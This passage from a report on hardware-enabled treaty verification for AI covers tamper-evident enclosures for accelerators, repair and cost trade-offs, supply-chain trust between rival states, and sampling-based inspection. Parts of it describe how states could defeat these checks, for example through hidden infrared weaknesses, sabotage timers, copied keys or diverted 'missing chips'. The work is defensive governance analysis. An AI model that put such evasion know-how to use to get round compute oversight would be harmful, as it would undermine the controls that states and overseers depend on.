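| 8 | 30% | 89% |
| 72 | 0.002% | 34% |

Even with the lower rate, staff would have to open about two racks in three every year. An eight-accelerator server would usually go a year without being opened, but about 45 per cent of such servers would need at least one repair over five years. These figures depend heavily on the one-in-ten assumption, and Blackwell racks may fail more or less often than the H100s that Meta used. Petrie and Aarne list how often accelerators need maintenance, and how far operators could reduce it, as a question for further study.

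Spare accelerators could reduce how often a sealed rack has to be opened, much as spare memory in a solid-state drive replaces worn-out sections. Suppose an operator needs only 64 of the 72 accelerators in a rack. At the lower failure rate, there is about a 90 per cent chance that no more than eight fail in five years. At the higher rate, the chance is only about 25 per cent over a single year. The operator has to buy 12.5 per cent more accelerators than it needs, although it could use the spares until others fail. Spares do not help if a shared part such as a power supply or pump breaks.

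The network also has to route around the dead accelerators. This is fairly simple in an NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches. Google arranges its TPU accelerators in a grid, where a single failed device disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

The alternative is supervised maintenance, in which an inspector, or someone watching through a trusted camera, observes the repair and then applies a new seal. An owner with 100,000 accelerators would need about four supervised repairs a day at the lower rate and about forty at the higher one. A large data centre could manage four a day, but each repair is also an opportunity to tamper. Technicians could instead swap the whole sealed unit for another and send the faulty one to a supervised workshop.

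Workshop repair works best with seals. Opening a wall that contains a PUF would destroy the device's key, so the workshop would have to fit a new wall and register a new identity. A tamper-responsive enclosure would need a way for authorised technicians to disarm it, and a state that had openly left a treaty would try to obtain or copy that method. Small enclosures that technicians discard rather than open would avoid this weakness, but some working parts would be thrown away with them.

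### Cost and timing

Petrie and Aarne typically consider a system a significant cost burden if it adds 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of a data centre, but they raise this threshold to 5 per cent if regulations require the system and 20 per cent if it has high-level support. For a data centre that costs $50,000 per accelerator, the thresholds are $500 to $1,000, $2,500 and $10,000 per accelerator. The eight spares in the rack example could exceed the 5 per cent threshold on their own, since accelerators make up a large part of a data centre's cost. Seals and cameras cost far less, but inspectors' wages and the time lost during repairs also count towards the total.

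Time is a tighter constraint. The technical report set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might use them for years. Building the protection into new accelerators would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne put the total at 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work, with 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older accelerators drop out of frontier development.

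Manufacturers would have finished between the end of 2028 and early 2033 if they had started in April 2025, or would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034 if they started in December 2026. The design estimate is rough, and slower growth in computing power would extend the range because older accelerators would remain competitive for longer. O'Gara and colleagues add that the stock of unprotected accelerators grows during the delay, so they especially value methods that engineers can retrofit to existing hardware.

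### Project 1

The first of four projects in Petrie and Aarne's development plan is a retrofitted tamper-evident enclosure, intended for use within one to three years. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years, or five months to two years for a team of five. Improving on the best existing hardware security would take longer.

The team would first study how data centres handle physical security and maintenance. It would then survey seals, locks and camera systems, including those that nuclear inspectors use, and test the most promising ones under realistic conditions. It would also write maintenance procedures that stop staff from disguising tampering as a repair. Finally, outside specialists would try to defeat the complete system (red-teaming), and users would test whether it disrupted normal work.

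Petrie and Aarne would like the project to develop tamper resistance as well, but they give it lower priority because they expect companies to develop it commercially to protect model weights. They also want to rely as little as possible on unproven technology. This makes sense for a quick first version, but commercial development may not produce what treaty enforcement requires. A company protecting its weights needs an enclosure that erases keys and data, but has little reason to pay for one that destroys its own accelerators.

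The whole plan, including a guarantee processor and software to check workloads, would cost $10 million to $100 million. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could follow within 2 to 4 years if the parts are easy to integrate with modern accelerators. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for the manufacturers.

### Prototypes and funding

Philanthropists started funding the work before the three reports appeared. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round to show that FlexHEG is feasible and advance the technology. Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, provided the money. The fund also supported the tamper-response work presented in BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025).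 The researchers destroyed an older Nvidia GPU but left safe containment to future work.

At least one company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes its product as preventing even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, whether the attacker wants to steal weights or disable a governance mechanism. This is the company's claim about its own product, and it needs published red-team results to support it. The Protocol Labs Network directory also lists a team designing open, tamper-proof GPU hardware. The team says it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and raised initial philanthropic funding.

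Strong enclosures exist at the scale of a server. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified at FIPS 140-2 level 4. This is better evidence that a whole server can have a tamper-responsive boundary than a small cryptographic card is. It is still weak evidence for AI data centres, because the certification does not show that the design could remove the heat of eight modern accelerators.

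Governments have funded related hardware. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) includes $4.8 million for GUARD, a secure GPU prototype that builds on mature commercial technology. The military wants GUARD for field equipment that an enemy might capture, so its designers can assume that the owner wants the protection to work. ARIA, which commissioned the FlexHEG reports, has since included tamper-resistant hardware in its Scaling Trust programme, according to its *Scaling Trust FAQs*. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for Proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million, with a March 2026 deadline. These grants could fund many things besides enclosures for accelerators.

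None of this work is a public red-team test of an enclosure around current AI accelerators in a working data centre, which Project 1 was supposed to deliver. In May 2025, O'Gara and colleagues also observed that nobody had extensively tested existing tamper protections on high-performance AI chips. They suggest practising on FPGAs if chip designers will not cooperate. Petrie is a co-author, so their assessment is not fully independent, but the other co-authors include several academic specialists in hardware security.

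### Who would pay for the enclosures

Petrie and colleagues expected much of the early demand to come from US export controls. The US government's AI Diffusion Framework, announced in January 2025, extended controls on AI chips and added controls on model weights. From 2026, approved companies deploying controlled models in a middle tier of countries would have had to protect the weights even from employees with physical access. Petrie and colleagues hoped such rules would lead companies to start with locks, seals and simple sensors, then improve them with experience.

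That demand did not materialise. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. Companies still have a commercial reason to protect their weights, but that gives them no reason to make an enclosure that a foreign government could inspect and trust. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* makes a more commercial case for verification, as a way to spread AI faster while limiting misuse.

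Petrie and colleagues also recommend that governments require tamper protection when they buy chips for high-security uses, and add it to their security standards for data centres. But they found no existing tamper-protection standard suitable for AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues propose extending requirements like those of FIPS 140 levels 3 and 4 to cover high-performance hardware. Until such a standard exists, governments buying protected accelerators have no agreed way to specify how strong the enclosure must be or to check whether a supplier has met that requirement.

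## How rival states could trust the enclosure and its supply chain

The engineers who design and build a secure enclosure may work for a state that the enclosure has to restrain. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that steers the design towards a wall with a hidden weakness to one kind of laser attack. They think it may be very hard to rule out such flaws. Physical barriers are hard to verify formally, so reviewers are mostly limited to testing attacks they already know, and may miss one known only to the state.

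Dalrymple excluded the security of the assembly chain from his August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*. Aarne and Petrie address it in their report on treaties, where they propose an international body that would approve a design, oversee its manufacture and keep track of the finished devices. The body would probably start with an interim standard based on existing technology, then look for a design that rivals could rely on for longer.

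### Who designs the enclosure

The cheapest way to get a design is to take an existing one and let every side examine it. Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial products are good enough, because their makers usually plan for weaker attackers than states and hurry to beat competitors, and buyers cannot easily judge how secure a chip is. Open-source projects avoid much of this problem, but the ones they name (OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4) provide security chips and the core of an operating system, not physical enclosures.

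Even a thorough review may not reveal why a designer made a particular choice. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, deliberately weakened two encryption standards, including the 1970s cipher DES. The agency helped design DES's internal tables, and outsiders suspected for more than a decade that they contained a backdoor. Cryptographers eventually found that the tables protected the cipher against a powerful attack that was still secret when DES came out. The agency also favoured a shorter key, which did weaken the cipher. Since experts took that long to understand a few tables of numbers, reviewers may also struggle to understand the design choices in an enclosure wall full of sensors.

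Aarne and Petrie therefore think that rivals may need to design the enclosure together from scratch. Each participant would have to justify its proposals against the alternatives, and the group would settle on choices that no major participant found suspicious. This should expose choices that have no good explanation, but some harmful choices will also have good explanations. For example, a state might argue for a thin silicon barrier because silicon conducts heat well. But near-infrared light passes through silicon, and laboratories use it to probe chips. A state with an unpublished infrared attack could make a sound argument for silicon and then use the attack to get through the barrier.

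If the rivals cannot work together, each bloc could make its own enclosure, with one inside the other. An owner in bloc A may know a secret way through A's enclosure but would still have to break through B's. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they did not expect the two to collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar arrangement for the guarantee processor, with one chip from each bloc. The device would lock if the two chips' outputs did not match. They think the project could survive a rise in overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent.

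The technical and inspection problems of putting one enclosure inside another may be greater than the added expense. Heat or coolant would have to pass through two barriers, and two tamper-responsive walls would produce about twice as many false alarms as one. The bloc that closes the inner enclosure would also handle the bare accelerator first, so the other bloc's inspectors would have to watch that step closely.

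Aarne and Petrie also describe a reciprocal arrangement that needs only one wall. Bloc A would make the enclosures for bloc B's accelerators, and B would make those for A's. Each bloc would want the enclosures it makes to be strong, because they restrain its rival. If A built in a secret way to open them, it would still need physical access to the devices in B's data centres to use it, and B could keep A's people out.

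This is probably the most attractive option for a tamper-evident enclosure, but a spy inside B's data centre could use A's secret way in to steal model weights. A could also make seals that break by themselves and then accuse B of tampering.

### Sabotage through the enclosure

A state will find it much harder to accept a rival's enclosure if the enclosure can destroy the accelerator inside. Bloc A could hide a timer or a signal-triggered circuit in Bloc B's enclosures and use it to disable B's accelerators during a crisis. Petrie and Aarne recognise sabotage as a risk of FlexHEG in general. They add that a saboteur might prefer to cause small, unpredictable errors that slow AI development, as the Stuxnet malware quietly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

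Petrie and colleagues separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. Aarne and Petrie would keep the bloc that designed an enclosure from getting the physical access it needs to exploit a backdoor. Neither measure stops a hidden timer, which works without a remote signal or physical access. Remote signals are also hard to block completely, because an enclosure that uses radio to sense tampering already contains a receiver.

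Aarne and Petrie reject having each bloc make the guarantee processors for its rival's chips, because a bloc could exploit hidden flaws in the licensing mechanism to restrict those chips. They still consider this kind of reciprocal manufacture promising for the enclosure, but their objection applies equally to an enclosure with a self-destruct mechanism.

Nesting does not solve the problem either. If either wall can destroy the accelerator, each bloc can sabotage the other's fleet. If both walls must trigger, an owner who knows how to disable its own bloc's wall can prevent the response. Petrie and Aarne note a similar risk with duplicate guarantee processors, where one compromised processor might be enough to disrupt the accelerator. Three processors could resolve a disagreement by majority vote, but doing the same with walls would require a third wall from a bloc that both rivals trusted.

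The owner's best defence is to take some of the rival's devices apart before relying on the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for monitoring devices that a rival would attach to AI chips. Both sides would use the same simple, open design. The owner would scan the devices, dismantle a random sample and physically limit what they can send or receive. Disconnecting them from the internet, for instance, makes it difficult to send a command to many at once. A saboteur who wants to disable a whole fleet therefore has to plant the trigger in many devices, and random dismantling has a good chance of finding it. A tamper-evident enclosure avoids most of this risk because it contains nothing that can destroy an accelerator.

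### From the factory to the buyer

A sound design gives no protection if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie propose a series of checks on production, mainly for the guarantee processor.

The overseers would lock the fabrication machines to the approved design, so that nobody could make a different chip without the international body's permission. Cameras would cover the factory, and each major bloc would keep a representative there. An organisation other than the manufacturer would test every chip, with chips assigned to testing facilities at random. The chips would travel between facilities in tamper-evident packaging.

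Inspectors would then take a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. They would feed these devices unexpected inputs, check that the tamper response works, and image the chips in detail to compare them with the design. The remaining devices would go to buyers at random, so that nobody could arrange to receive a particular batch.

To get a batch of altered chips to a chosen buyer, an attacker would have to corrupt several machines while the overseers watched, control a testing facility and rig the random draws. The final sample would also have to miss the altered chips. Aarne and Petrie conclude that attackers would probably find an easier route than the production process. Baker and colleagues' interview with a person experienced in hardware manufacturing supports this for the chips. The interviewee said that many people in a company would normally know about a change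 to a chip's mask, the template that defines its circuits. But an enclosure also contains meshes, sensors and perhaps batteries or capacitors, and the overseers would need comparable checks on all the companies that supply these parts.

Imaging a chip is slow and destroys it. Technicians remove the layers, of which a modern chip can have up to 100, one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the layers among many copies of the chip, or examining only the parts that matter for security. Someone then has to confirm that the circuit in the images matches the design files. The researchers list that step as an open research problem, along with the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures.

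Imaging would not reveal a stolen key either. If an enclosure derives its key from a mesh, someone who recorded the mesh's measurements in the factory might be able to compute the key and forge attestations without touching the device. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party overseeing production publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so that others can check that the tables agree. Comparing the tables would expose a counterfeit device but not a copied key. Baker and colleagues recommend a way to revoke keys, which helps once someone discovers the theft.

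Aarne and Petrie would publish the oversight procedures and pay specialists, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat them. They argue that secrecy would achieve little because the main attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway. Baker and colleagues are more open to keeping some details confidential, so that cheaters also have to worry about checks they do not know about. The two positions are compatible if the overseers publish the rules and keep only the random choices secret.

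### What sampling can catch

If inspectors select each device independently with probability *p*, the chance of selecting at least one of *n* compromised devices is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Aarne and Petrie mislabel this formula as the chance of selecting none, which is (1 − *p*)^*n*, but they correctly interpret the result as a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of a thousand compromised devices.

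That figure assumes that inspectors recognise every compromised device they select. If they recognise each one with probability *q*, the chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. The table uses a sampling rate of one in a thousand.

| Compromised devices | Chance of discovery if inspectors recognise every flaw | Chance of discovery if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
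| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 92% |

Sampling works well against a state that wants to hide a large training run, especially when combined with random allocation of devices to buyers. A state that buys a tenth of all devices would then have to compromise about 100,000 to receive 10,000 compromised ones. At that scale, inspectors would almost certainly find one, even if they recognised only half of the compromised devices they selected.

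The chance of discovery is lower for flaws that only imaging can reveal. To save money, Aarne and Petrie would let inspectors image just some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten, the sampling rate for these flaws would fall to one in 10,000, and the chance of catching at least one of a thousand compromised devices would drop from 63 to about 10 per cent. Comparing devices with the approved design cannot reveal a flaw in the design itself, because every device would match. For that kind of flaw, *q* is zero unless a tester finds the attack.

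Sampling gives very little assurance against theft of model weights, because a thief may need only one compromised device, and a single device has a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping selection. Random allocation makes it harder for a state to receive a device it has compromised, but the state could overcome this by planting a few more. If it planted ten and bought a tenth of all devices, it would have about a 65 per cent chance of receiving at least one, while the inspectors would have about a 1 per cent chance of selecting any. If a foreign developer then let the state run a model privately on its FlexHEG devices, the state could use the compromised one to copy the weights.

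Inspectors could sample more devices, but the cost rises quickly. If a hundred devices were compromised, inspectors would have to sample about 3 per cent of production for a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one, and dismantling that many would destroy much expensive hardware. If only one were compromised, they would have to sample 95 per cent for the same chance of selecting it. Testing enclosures before they are fitted to accelerators would be much cheaper, but it would miss tampering during final assembly.

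### After delivery

The owner can still open a device that left the factory intact. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have the international body keep a registry of who owns each device and, ideally, where it is. Inspectors would visit a random selection, check that the registered owner still has the devices, and look for signs of tampering. By the same sampling formula, if inspectors check 1 per cent of a fleet each year, they have a 63 per cent chance of selecting at least one of a hundred opened devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance if the owner has opened ten.

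Between visits, each device could log when it had power, and the owner would have to explain any gaps. This would make it riskier to switch a device off and tamper with it. A trusted party could install tamper-resistant cameras, positioned so that the footage does not reveal what the cluster is computing. Devices could also verify their approximate location. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction, so that a state could not declare working devices broken and use them to practise opening enclosures.

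A state might also claim to have lost devices, which Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". Suppose a country has a million accelerators and normally loses one in a thousand. It could divert several hundred without attracting much attention. That is too few for a large training run but plenty for fine-tuning. One remedy is to refuse operating licences to missing devices so that they stop working, but then the enclosure has to withstand tampering by an owner who faces no inspections and has unlimited time.

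Aarne and Petrie also expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations. The agencies might look for unexplained buildings in satellite images, investigate possible front companies, or notice that a rival's AI researchers have suddenly changed their behaviour. Aarne and Petrie point to the agencies' record of finding secret nuclear sites for international inspectors to investigate. One of their examples is Operation Outside the Box, in which Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. But Israel bombed the site before the inspectors could visit it, and a state that discovers secret tampering may also prefer to act alone.

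Baker and colleagues also propose whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. These could expose attempts to defeat the hardware, since people have to find the flaws, alter the chip design or open the devices. They warn that automation may reduce the number of people who work on AI, and so the number who could report such attempts. But opening enclosures will probably require people for longer than writing software will.

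### What the registry costs

Aarne and Petrie think the registry, which the 2024 memo hoped to avoid, would become unnecessary only under three conditions:

- Every device is perfectly tamper-proof and disables itself beyond repair when it detects tampering.
- The devices can always block violations, so that nobody has to deter violators with punishment.
- Nobody is worried that chips without FlexHEG protection might be used to break the rules.

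They consider it very unlikely that all three will hold when states first rely seriously on the technology. A better enclosure would help mainly with the first. The third depends on the large stock of unprotected accelerators, which the international body would also have to register and inspect.

The loss of privacy from a registry matters little to a company whose data centres are already publicly known, but far more to a military or an intelligence agency, because a rival could use the list to choose targets for espionage or attack. Baker and colleagues suggest that representatives of the host state accompany inspectors at all times, as they do in nuclear arms control. This can protect what is inside a building but cannot keep its location secret. States will therefore be tempted to leave their most sensitive data centres off the registry, even though rivals would most want to inspect those.
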